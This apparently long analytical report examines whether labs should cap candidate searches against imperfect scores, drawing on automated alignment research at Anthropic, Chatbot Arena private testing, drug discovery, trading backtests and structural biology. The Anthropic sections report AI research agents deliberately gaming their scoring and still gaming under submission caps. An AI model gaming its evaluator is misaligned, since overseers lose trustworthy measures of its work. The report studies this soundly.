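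A construction that works in every tested case may fail in the next one. *Evolving Local Corrections* stresses that AlphaEvolve does not prove theorems. Mathematicians still have to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics and prove the general result. Other AI systems can sometimes write the proof. In one problem about finite fields, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, Deep Think proved it correct, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean, software that checks every step.

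Specifying a problem may take more human work than it seems. Georgiev and colleagues needed at most a few hours on average to set up a problem. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Those months include repeated revision after seeing results, while the few hours cover only the initial setup. A laboratory that skipped the revision would probably solve a different problem from the one it intended.

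OpenAI's October 2026 release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, consists of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, which can be checked exactly, and OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors. For the results with Lean proofs, limiting the number of attempts would mostly have meant fewer theorems. For the others, the proxy for correctness is whether an argument convinces its readers, and a wrong argument can also convince them.

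Lean can also verify a theorem that differs from the one in the manuscript, for instance when a definition leaves out a condition. A cap is unlikely to prevent this, because a misstated theorem is often easier to prove than the intended one and the first few attempts may succeed. A mathematician can catch the error by reading the formal statement and its definitions, which are usually far shorter than the proof.

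Few subjects have evaluators this good. *The Calibration Turn* notes that complex biology, clinical medicine and social science often lack evaluators that are cheap, clear and low in noise.

### Automated researchers at Anthropic

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, mostly lacks such evaluators too. Anthropic has tried automating parts of it that do have a numerical score. In April 2026, it published a study of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. This resembles the problem people face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

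Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent proposed ideas, ran experiments in its own sandbox and shared its findings with the others. The proxy score was the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy),

where the ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent, the ceiling is 80 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the PGR is 0.75.

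Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000. They could submit an unlimited number of candidates to the test set, so 0.97 is the best result of a long search and somewhat overstates their performance. Random variation alone is unlikely to explain such a large lead, but the agents might have found methods that work only on this dataset and these two small models.

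The follow-up tests suggest that this was partly true. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one with a PGR of 0.78, so the production result provides little evidence about the best method.

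The April study also contains a laboratory's explicit rejection of one possible limit, a cap on submissions. Agents in this study and its successor sometimes gamed the scoring, and the researchers excluded the cases they detected. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions make the gaming worse. But in their experience, a cap suppressed it only when extremely strict, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of search. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still gamed the scoring.

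This is a brief remark about the setup, and it doesn't show how gaming varies with the size of the cap. If it holds more widely, it considerably weakens the theoretical case for a cap. The earlier calculations treated an exploit as an accident that happens once in 200 attempts, but an agent that understands the scorer can look for a flaw deliberately and may need only a few attempts to use it. The agent can also develop ideas in its sandbox between submissions, so a limit on official scoring doesn't limit the search itself to the same extent.

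A cap would also have removed much of what made the agents useful. Anthropic suggests that running many cheap experiments may compensate for a lack of research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth trying. A capped laboratory would need better ideas per attempt. One inexpensive way to get more out of each attempt is to give every agent a different starting direction, even a vague one. In the April study, assigning directions led to faster progress and a higher final score, while agents without them soon converged on similar ideas.

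### Ten alignment failures

More effort went into the scoring in the second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). Its agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each behavior for 48 hours or until progress stopped, whichever came first. Each candidate method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

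The agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluator computed how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, and then took the geometric mean of these results. This penalizes neglecting one benchmark more than an ordinary average would. A method that closes 90, 90 and 10 percent of three gaps has an ordinary average of 63 percent but a geometric mean of 43 percent. The agents never saw the test examples. A separate model read their code before training, and the evaluator disqualified methods that significantly damaged general ability.

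Chen and colleagues report that the winning methods closed between 26 percent (for flattery) and 96 percent (for exploiting flawed objectives) of the gap. The agents tried between 44 and 221 methods per failure. On a benchmark hidden from the agents, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on this benchmark and tested it in conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the bad behavior. It did better than the untrained model in almost every case, and also helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

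A method could beat an untrained model even after the search had begun to overoptimize, so two other results are more informative about a cap. Scores in the provoked conversations improved as the agents' benchmark scores rose, with no sign of overoptimization over the range the agents searched. But when the agents optimized a single benchmark instead of several, the result did not generalize. On these tasks, using a broader proxy score let the result generalize without reducing the number of candidates.

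The protection was incomplete because the test for damage to general ability could miss drops as large as 11 to 13 points. The reported method lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain drops in all ten cases. A laboratory that adopted these methods would have lost some ability to follow instructions without seeing the loss in either the score being optimized or the damage test.

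Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the failures from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. However, the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and on three of the failures none of their ideas both passed the ability test and scored above zero.

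Chen and colleagues also warn that the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. Humans contributed only about four ideas per failure. If agent methods and human ideas had come from the same distribution of scores, the agents would have had a 150 in 154 chance of the highest score on any one failure and an 83 percent chance of winning all seven. Their seven wins are therefore what one would expect even if their individual ideas were no better. The result is still useful to the laboratory, because an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for the researchers. But the agents won largely because they made more attempts, which a cap limits. The figure of 6.4 hours suggests that a laboratory with a moderate cap would still match one-shot human ideas, though it could fall behind a rival that ran its agents for the full two days.

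In an early trial on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 over about 60 hours. The model trained on the best set scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The trial was promising but harder to judge, because this time the agents optimized directly for results on the provoked conversations, which were therefore no longer an independent check.

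### Errors that reviewers miss

Both studies chose problems with a clear score. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider the parts of alignment research that have no clear score, such as judging what a set of experiments implies about whether a new model is safe. They call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" because the tasks lack clear criteria and human judgment about them is systematically wrong. They argue that optimizing research for human approval removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

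Suppose that 10 percent of research outputs contain an error that a reviewer would catch and 2 percent contain one that the reviewer would miss. Review reduces the share of accepted outputs that are wrong to about 2 percent, but the reviewer cannot detect any of the remaining errors. The danger grows if the pipeline picks the most convincing output and the hidden errors make an output more convincing, for instance by producing a cleaner result. Those outputs are then exploits, and a larger search is more likely to select one.

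In that situation a cap looks valuable, but nobody could demonstrate its value because the laboratory has no better score to check against. The cap would also address only part of the problem, since the pressure that Bowkis and colleagues describe comes mainly from training models on human feedback. Two laboratories that use the same model start with the same tendency toward persuasive output, however many candidates they compare. Bowkis and colleagues also expect large volumes of AI-written research to make reviewers hurry. A cap on finished outputs might help with that, because a laboratory that produces less can read it more carefully.

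Their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often such errors occur. They note that later work exposes mistakes in most fields, but they think a mistake in alignment might come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous system. Chen and colleagues reply that their tasks are safer to automate because benchmark scores rather than human judgment determine what works. This is reasonable for the ten failures, though they concede that benchmarks are only proxies for how a deployed model behaves.

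### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Outsiders can't see most of what happens inside a laboratory, and many of them judge AI companies by leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has been one of the most influential. Visitors enter a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard converts the votes into scores so that a model with score s_A should beat one with score s_B with probability

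1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400)).

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64 percent of the votes, and a lead of 11 points to winning 51.6 percent.

Companies could test unreleased models on the site under false names and receive the scores privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified 27 variants that Meta tested in the weeks before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. According to the paper's abstract, Meta then made one model public, and it ranked second. Google had 10 variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private tests by academic laboratories.

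In effect, this was a research pipeline that used the leaderboard as its proxy. If a rival had entered one model and all 28 models had been equally good, the rival would have had a 1 in 28 chance of the highest score, by the same calculation that gave 10 in 1,010 earlier. A laboratory that limits itself to one entry can therefore expect to rank lower, even if its model is just as good.

The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but elsewhere in the paper they report about 50 points from testing 20. These figures can't both describe the same set of models. If scores are normally distributed, the first implies a standard deviation of 65 points between variants, and the second implies 27. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulation depends entirely on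 an arbitrary choice of this spread. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive.

Both sides had an interest in the answer. Most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their site. But the two sides were also largely measuring different things. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators' technical reply, explains that their simulation used identical models, so only chance separated the scores. A rough calculation supports their figure. With n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 identical models would appear about 14 points better than it is.

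Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena answers that the margins of error overlap. That is true, but it also means a company can gain places by luck. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that could see both scores would have gained 38 points by releasing the higher-scoring version, although these margins of error also overlap.

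Fresh votes remove the part of such a gain that comes from chance, but not the part that comes from a real difference in what voters like. The operators see nothing wrong with the second part, because they think a benchmark should help companies find their best model. How well it does this depends on how closely votes track true value, since a model that wins votes through its style may keep its lead indefinitely without being more useful. Willison (2025) quotes the operators as saying that Meta's Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer.

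The operators also stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases, so the company cannot advertise the highest score from its tests. Willison replied that this misses the main point, because a company can test dozens of models and release the one that scored highest.

Private tests also gave companies data to train on. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the site's questions rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. In a separate experiment, Singh and colleagues increased the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the gain on the live leaderboard could be quite different. If it were similar, a company that tested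 few variants would lose standing both because it had fewer scores to choose from and because it had less data to train on.

### The rules since 2025

Singh and colleagues asked the operators to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each company to a fixed number of variants at a time, such as three. The operators did not adopt the limit. Instead, they announced that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes.

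Arena's April 2026 rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), apply a similar label to any model that a company tested anonymously before release, until the model has "enough" new votes. A company that launches a model on the site before releasing it publicly must also confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, which directly addresses the kind of confusion that Llama 4 caused. The rules still allow all companies to test several variants, with no stated maximum, and to withdraw them and keep their scores private.

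A provisional label reduces the reward for luck but might not remove it. If the earlier votes still count, a model with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones keeps 60 percent of its lucky gain, or about 8 of the 14 points in the calculation above. News coverage also tends to come at launch, when luck affects the score most.

A laboratory that chooses to test one variant therefore still competes with rivals that can test as many as Arena has room for. The proposed limit of three variants would have raised that laboratory's chance of outscoring an equally good rival from 1 in 28 to 1 in 4.

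## Evidence from drug discovery, trading and structural biology

Competitors in other fields were using imperfect scores to choose among candidates long before AI systems did research, and they have since learned how good many of their choices were. Drug companies screen millions of chemicals, traders test strategies on past prices, and structural biologists race to publish protein structures. The drug industry's record bears on whether accuracy matters more than quantity, and trading data show how strategies chosen through long searches perform afterwards. Structural biology offers the best test of whether competition itself makes researchers less careful.

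### Drug discovery: a better test or more candidates

Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, even though research tools improved greatly. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) tries to explain how drug research became much less productive even as it became much faster.

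In the simplest version of Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate drug has a score on a laboratory test and a true performance in patients. The two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, which they call predictive validity and which is the same quantity as proxy accuracy. The company keeps any candidate whose score exceeds a threshold. With a higher threshold, it has to test more candidates for each one it keeps, about 100 if the threshold is 2.32 standard deviations above average and about 1,000 if it is 3.09.

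Scannell and Bosley calculate the chance that a selected candidate is good enough to succeed, whereas the earlier formula for selection under noise gave the winner's average value. Their approach suits drug discovery because a drug that narrowly fails its trials is worth little. They find that when good candidates are rare, raising ρ by 0.1 can help more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

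How far this holds depends on the size of the search. The table shows the model's estimates of the chance that a candidate the company keeps is good, assuming that one in 10,000 of all candidates is good.

| Candidates tested for each one kept | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35% | 0.52% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 4.5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.6% | 18% |

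For a company that tests a million candidates, the more accurate test helps slightly more than screening a hundred times as many, which would raise the chance to 17 percent. For one that tests 10,000, it helps slightly more than screening ten times as many. But a company that tests only 100 would gain more from testing 1,000 than from improving its test by 0.1, even if one candidate in 100 is good. Most of the research agents described earlier made between ten and a few hundred attempts. At that scale, a capped laboratory can't rely on a slightly better score to make up for making a tenth as many attempts.

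Scannell gives a simpler version in the University of Oxford's *Better engine, worse compass*. He suggests that a company that finds one useful drug per 100 compounds at a correlation of 0.9 would have to test 1,000 at 0.8 and 10,000 at 0.7. This conveys the idea, but it implies that every 0.1 drop in correlation requires ten times as many compounds, and the model has no such fixed rate.

Drug companies test candidates in stages, first in the laboratory, then in animals and finally in people. If T is the share of good candidates that a stage passes and F the share of bad ones, the ratio of good to bad candidates after three stages is

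(A/U) · (T₁/F₁) · (T₂/F₂) · (T₃/F₃),

where A/U is the ratio at the start. Suppose there is one good candidate for every 10,000 bad ones, and each stage passes 50 percent of the good and 5 percent of the bad. Each stage then improves the ratio tenfold, and the survivors include one good candidate for every ten bad ones. A stage that passes good and bad candidates at the same rate contributes nothing.

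Scannell and Bosley point out that a useless stage in drug discovery can look successful for years. If an early test agrees closely with the next test but not with results in patients, the company's early choices will seem sound until clinical trials. Similarly, an exploit can pass several automatic checks in a research pipeline if they all share a flaw.

### Why drug research became less productive

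The model shows that a modest fall in accuracy could have cancelled huge gains in speed. Scannell and Bosley suggest that accuracy did fall, but only as a hypothesis. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, which they wrote with colleagues in 2022, expanded on this and argued that the best tests fell out of use because they had succeeded. Experiments on stomach acid, for example, led to drugs so effective that companies had little reason to look for more. Cancer cell lines predicted success in patients poorly and yielded few good drugs, so researchers went on using them for decades.

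Scannell and colleagues also suspect that companies sometimes gave up more accuracy for speed than they realized. Their clearest example is the search for antibacterial drugs. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds in live animals. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, companies tested about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial proteins and found less. But the earlier researchers also had the advantage of searching before the easiest drugs had been found.

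Productivity may also have declined because it became harder for a new drug to satisfy regulators and compete with drugs already on sale. Scannell and Bosley's model can represent this as a higher threshold for a good candidate. Suppose a company tests 10,000 candidates for each one it keeps, and good candidates become ten times rarer. With accuracy unchanged at ρ = 0.5, its chance of success would fall from 2.3 percent to about 0.45 percent. Regulators may also have demanded larger trials, which would raise the cost per drug even if companies chose candidates as well as before.

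Separating these explanations would require direct measurements of accuracy, which companies rarely have. They try in people only the candidates that passed the earlier tests, so they never learn how the rejected ones would have performed. Even Scannell cautions that it isn't clear how much of the problem comes from having used up the best tests and how much from choosing poor ones. The difference matters to a capped laboratory because a rival that screened fewer compounds with a better test could have beaten these companies only if better tests were still available.

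Some later history supports the emphasis on accuracy. Companies could not practically develop drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly until scientists got its genetic material to replicate reliably in cell cultures, which provided a usable test. Drug approvals in the United States have also risen since 2010. Scannell and colleagues cite an analysis that attributes the rise partly to better matching of drugs to patients' genetics and partly to a focus on rare diseases with simple genetic causes. However, moving to diseases that are easier to model does not make a company better at judging drug candidates for the harder ones.

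The most useful lesson for automated research may be that companies found the problem hard to notice. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the combined accuracy of all decisions before human trials from 0.5 to 0.7 could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars per candidate entering those trials. But distinguishing these two values with confidence would take hundreds of samples, while a manager can count the compounds tested each week. A research laboratory can also count experiments much more easily than it can measure ρ.

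In other respects drug companies had better reasons than most AI laboratories to select carefully. Failed candidates account for most of the cost of drug development, and the companies pay for them, though patients in trials bear some of the risk. A regulator also eventually tests the candidates the companies select. An automated pipeline may spend five minutes on a candidate, and its laboratory can publish or deploy the result without any comparable test. The laboratory may be able to learn whether the result is correct sooner than a drug company, which waits years, but it has less reason to find out if someone else suffers the consequences of a mistake.

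### Trading: long searches and disappointing winners

Testing a candidate costs much less in trading. Before risking money on a strategy, a trader usually runs a backtest, which calculates how the strategy would have performed on past prices. A computer can run thousands of backtests, so the trader can keep changing the strategy's rules until the results look good. Most backtests report a Sharpe ratio, the strategy's average return above that of a safe investment divided by the volatility of its returns. Traders generally regard an annual ratio of 1 as good.

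*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a trader can get high simulated performance by trying relatively few versions of a strategy. By a rough calculation, the Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy over five years of data varies around zero with a standard error of about 1/√5, or 0.45. The best of ten independent worthless strategies will therefore have a ratio of about 0.7 on average, the best of 45 about 1.0 and the best of 1,000 about 1.45.

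Investors rarely learn how many versions of a strategy a trader tried, so they can't correct for that number. A trader who stops after ten versions will therefore look worse than one who stops after 1,000, even if both strategies are worthless. Stopping early hurts the trader's standing with investors but doesn't make the strategy any less valuable.

Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that glitters is not gold*, tested how such winners perform on new data. They studied 888 algorithms that users had written on Quantopian, a now-closed website for building and testing trading strategies. They had at least six months of price data from after each algorithm was finished. The Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in performance on this later data, a correlation below 0.16. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms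 whose users had run more backtests.

If the proxy accuracy really was 0.16, the normal model implies that a trader who tried 10 strategies instead of 1,000 would have given up only about 0.27 standard deviations of true value. But 0.16 probably understates how well a backtest identifies a good strategy, because over six months luck alone gives an annual Sharpe ratio a standard error of about 1.4. If the true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 1, they would explain only a third of the variation in six-month results, and a measured correlation of 0.16 would correspond to about 0.27 with the true ratio. Selection lowers the measured correlation further, because many of the 888 algorithms were already the best of their authors' attempts.

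More backtests went with larger gaps, as one would expect if searching caused the disappointment, but this link doesn't prove that it did. Users chose how many backtests to run, and they may have run more when an idea was weak and needed a lot of adjustment, or when a strategy had many settings and was easy to overfit. Settling the question would require assigning the number of backtests at random.

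*Avoiding Overfit Bias*, a post on Quantopian's forum, reports that algorithms with excellent backtests usually failed immediately. The post argues that market changes were therefore an unlikely cause, since a profitable pattern tends to fade as more people trade on it, which should make an algorithm fail gradually. This is one user's impression, but the speed of failure is a sensible way to distinguish overfitting from a fading pattern.

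Wiecki and colleagues also found that a machine-learning model using many features of each backtest predicted later performance much better than the Sharpe ratio alone. It explained 17 percent of the variation in later performance on algorithms it had not seen, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41. As in the AIRA2 experiments, improving the score gave an advantage that didn't depend on searching less.

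Trading resembles automated research in that testing another candidate takes almost no effort and everyone keeps reusing the same data. But a machine-learning laboratory can often collect a new test set or repeat a run with a different random seed, whereas a trader can't get new data for the last five years. Markets are also much noisier than most machine-learning experiments, so the Quantopian correlation is a poor estimate of ρ in a typical research pipeline. The two fields may be most alike in who bears the losses. A trader who manages other people's money passes most of the losses on to investors, who usually find out only after months or years.

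### Structural biology: does rivalry make work worse?

The drug and trading evidence concerns selection and does little to show whether competition makes people careless. Hill and Stein studied that question in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large biological molecules. To determine a structure, a scientist usually grows a crystal of the protein, exposes it to X-rays and fits a model to the data. Spending more time on the crystal or the model generally produces a better structure, but it gives another team more time to publish first.

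Hill and Stein needed separate measures of how important a project was, how much competition it faced and how well the scientists did it:

- **Potential** is the number of citations that a structure could be expected to attract, as a percentile. They predicted it from facts known before the project began, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it.
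- **Competition** is whether two teams were in a race, meaning that the losing team had already submitted a nearly identical protein when the winner's structure became public.
- **Quality** combines three technical measures of how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data held back from the fitting, and how many parts of the model have physically implausible angles.

The quality score is unusually good for this purpose because it doesn't depend on how interesting the protein is and because the archive calculates or checks each measure itself.

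In Hill and Stein's main sample of 20,434 structures, projects at the 90th percentile of potential were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th, from a base of about 6 percent. Scientists finished the high-potential projects about two and a half months faster, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Much of the difference remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, so careless scientists choosing the important proteins can't explain all of it.

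Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to work with. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the quality difference by only about a tenth, but size is an incomplete measure of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map many different proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less to gain from being first. If difficulty explained the lower quality of important structures, the structures from these groups should have shown the same decline in quality.

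Quality also fell with potential in the structural genomics groups, but only by about a quarter of a standard deviation over the same range. The decline among other scientists was about 0.4 standard deviations larger, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. A general difference in skill is unlikely to explain the gap, because both kinds of scientist did work of similar quality on the least important proteins. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate, because the structural genomics groups may have felt some competition too.

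The direct comparison is less convincing. Structures that were in a race had almost the same quality as those that were not (a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.03). Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists respond to the races they fear, while the archive shows only races that reached a late stage. They tried to avoid this problem by comparing human proteins, which attract more competition, with proteins from other organisms. They estimated that the extra competition for human proteins had a large effect on quality, equivalent to 0.2 standard deviations. But this method works only if human proteins differ in quality for no other reason, which is difficult to establish.

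Hill and Stein avoided these problems with a survey experiment that assigned competition at random. They asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those who read that a rival was probably working on the same thing said they would spend 11 months finishing it, compared with 17 months for those who read that a rival was unlikely. Their planned quality checks, such as repeating the main experiment, fell by only 3.4 percent overall. Responses from more than 8,000 researchers in several fields mostly pointed in the same direction. People may not do what they say they would, but the result suggests that believing they have a rival is enough to make scientists hurry.

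The penalty for losing a race is smaller than one might expect from this behavior. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same archive, found that teams who finished second were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. They were about 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal, and their papers received 21 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science*. Researchers at a capped laboratory might feel strong pressure to drop the cap even if finishing second would harm them only moderately.

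Other teams later recovered most of the quality lost to haste by solving the same structures again, but they usually had to start with a new crystal. Hill and Stein give the example of a scientist who could produce a good structure in a year or a poor one in six months. If she rushes and someone else later spends a year doing it properly, the good structure has taken a year and a half of work. Using a figure of about $120,000 per structure, they estimate that this repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion under a wider range of assumptions.

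These results concern haste rather than overoptimization, because the structural biologists were not choosing the highest scorer among many candidates. The results are most relevant to a laboratory that caps its search to spend more time checking the winners, since competition seems to reduce that time. Hill and Stein expect the same pattern wherever researchers agree on which problems are important, lose something by finishing second and can steadily improve their work by spending longer on it. Automated research on a well-known benchmark meets the first two conditions, and it meets the third when the extra time goes into rescoring or review.

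A poor result may be easier to fix in automated research than in structural biology, because repeating an experiment can take minutes and doesn't require a new crystal, but someone has to notice the problem first. The Protein Data Bank can score a structure as soon as it is submitted, whereas a laboratory may discover that a training recipe only exploited the evaluation after other teams have built on it.

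## Models of rivalry: when one laboratory can act alone

The biologists in Hill and Stein's study planned to hurry once they believed they had a rival. A laboratory that caps its search may feel the same pressure, but whether it should give in depends on how much the cap lowers its chance of winning and on who bears the consequences if an uncapped search goes wrong. A small game built on the probabilities from the statistical theory gives a rough answer. Published models of technology races, academic publishing and hiring add features the game leaves out, although none addresses candidate caps directly.

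### A game with two laboratories

Two equal laboratories compete for a prize worth 100 points. Each chooses whether to score 10 candidates or 1,000 without knowing the other's choice, and scoring the extra 990 subtracts 5 points from a laboratory's payoff. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one scores 10, under the normal model it has a 40 percent chance of winning with a noisy proxy (ρ = 0.2) and a 4 percent chance with an accurate one (ρ = 0.9). If the judges award the prize by proxy score, its chance is about 1 percent.

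In the earlier example of an exploitable proxy, one candidate in 200 is an exploit and the proxy is accurate for the rest. The uncapped laboratory almost certainly selects an exploit, which is worth no more than an average candidate. The capped laboratory has a 95 percent chance of avoiding exploits. When it does, its selection is better than an average candidate about 98 percent of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, the capped laboratory wins about 95 percent of contests judged by true value.

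The table gives each laboratory's average payoff in points.

| Case | Both cap | Only one caps: capped laboratory | Only one caps: uncapped laboratory | Neither caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy proxy | 50 | 40 | 55 | 45 |
| Accurate proxy | 50 | 4 | 91 | 45 |
| Exploitable proxy | 50 | 95 | 0 | 45 |
| Prize awarded by proxy score | 50 | 1 | 94 | 45 |

With the exploitable proxy, a laboratory does better by capping optimization, whatever its rival does. It gets 50 points instead of 0 if the rival caps, and 95 instead of 45 if the rival doesn't. It can therefore cap without an agreement with its rival, but it must know that the exploits exist.

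In the other three cases a laboratory does better by not capping, again whatever its rival does. Yet these cases are prisoner's dilemmas, because if both laboratories capped, they would win just as often without spending resources on the extra search. A laboratory that breaks a joint cap gains only 5 points with the noisy proxy, but 41 with the accurate one and 44 when the judges go by proxy score.

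More generally, write p for the capped laboratory's chance against an uncapped rival and k for the cost of the extra search as a fraction of the prize. Against a capped rival, the laboratory compares 1/2 with 1 − p − k. Against an uncapped rival, it compares p with 1/2 − k. Both comparisons favour the cap when

k > 1/2 − p.

A laboratory with the noisy proxy would therefore prefer to cap only if the extra search cost more than 10 percent of the prize. With the accurate proxy, the threshold is 46 percent. A five-minute training run will rarely cost that much, though a run that lasts weeks might.

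If search is free and only winning matters, a joint cap gains the laboratories nothing, but it can help them if they also care about what they produce. Suppose judges pick the winner by proxy score, the proxy has the same rare exploits, and each laboratory values its own result at 20 points per σ of true value. Each laboratory then gets 76 points under a joint cap, while two uncapped laboratories get 50 each and mostly produce exploits. But if only one laboratory breaks the cap, it gets 99 and its rival gets 27. Once both are uncapped, they can see that they are rewarding themselves for worthless results, but neither has a reason to stop alone, because its payoff would fall from 50 to 27.

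The noisy case looks worse for the capped laboratory over many rounds, because small losses add up. Having more rivals also hurts it. In a single round against nine uncapped laboratories, its chance of winning is about 6 percent, compared with 10 percent if it searched as hard as they did.

Laboratories that compete repeatedly could try to sustain a joint cap by threatening to abandon it if anyone cheats. A laboratory that cheats gains 1/2 − p − k once and then loses k in every later contest. Suppose the contests are separate and the extra search costs 5 percent of the prize. With the noisy proxy, the threat deters cheating if each laboratory values the next contest at least half as much as the current one. With the accurate proxy, that figure rises to 89 percent.

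The threat also works only if someone notices the cheating, and outsiders can't see how many candidates a laboratory scored. With the noisy proxy, a laboratory that cheats wins 60 percent of contests instead of 50, so its rival would need nearly 200 contests to detect the difference reliably from results alone. Cheating with an accurate proxy would show up much sooner, so the joint cap is hardest to check when the proxy is noisy, which is also when threats can most easily sustain it.

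### Harm to other people

So far only the laboratories have had anything to lose. Suppose that each uncapped search also causes expected harm h, as a fraction of the prize, perhaps because some laboratories deploy exploits before anyone checks them. If a laboratory bears a share b of the harm from its own search, it prefers to cap when

k + bh > 1/2 − p.

With the noisy proxy, search costs of 5 percent and harm of 20 percent, the laboratory will cap only if it bears more than a quarter of the harm. For society, however, one of the laboratories wins the prize either way, so the cap saves the full 25 percent in search costs and harm and loses only the value of a somewhat better result. If that value is less than 25 percent of the prize, the cap benefits society even when the laboratory bears none of the harm and would lose 5 points by capping alone.

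*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes the same distinction in a model of AI companies that choose how fast to advance. Each company gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe. In an illustrative calibration, three racing companies get through the period of rapid AI progress in 18 months, while a common rule on how much they put into research would stretch it to 69 months. The contest for leadership accounts for 65 percent of the extra risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, and for 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent (both figures are averages of two methods of calculation).

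In this model, even a company that did not care about winning would go too fast, because others would bear some of the risk. Gan also finds that safety audits without a speed limit do not slow the race, since each company gains as much as before from speeding up. The figures depend on assumptions about catastrophe that nobody can test, but the point about audits applies equally to caps on optimization. If an audit catches no exploits and does not change the reward for a high score, a laboratory is as tempted as before to search harder.

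### Races in which shortcuts work

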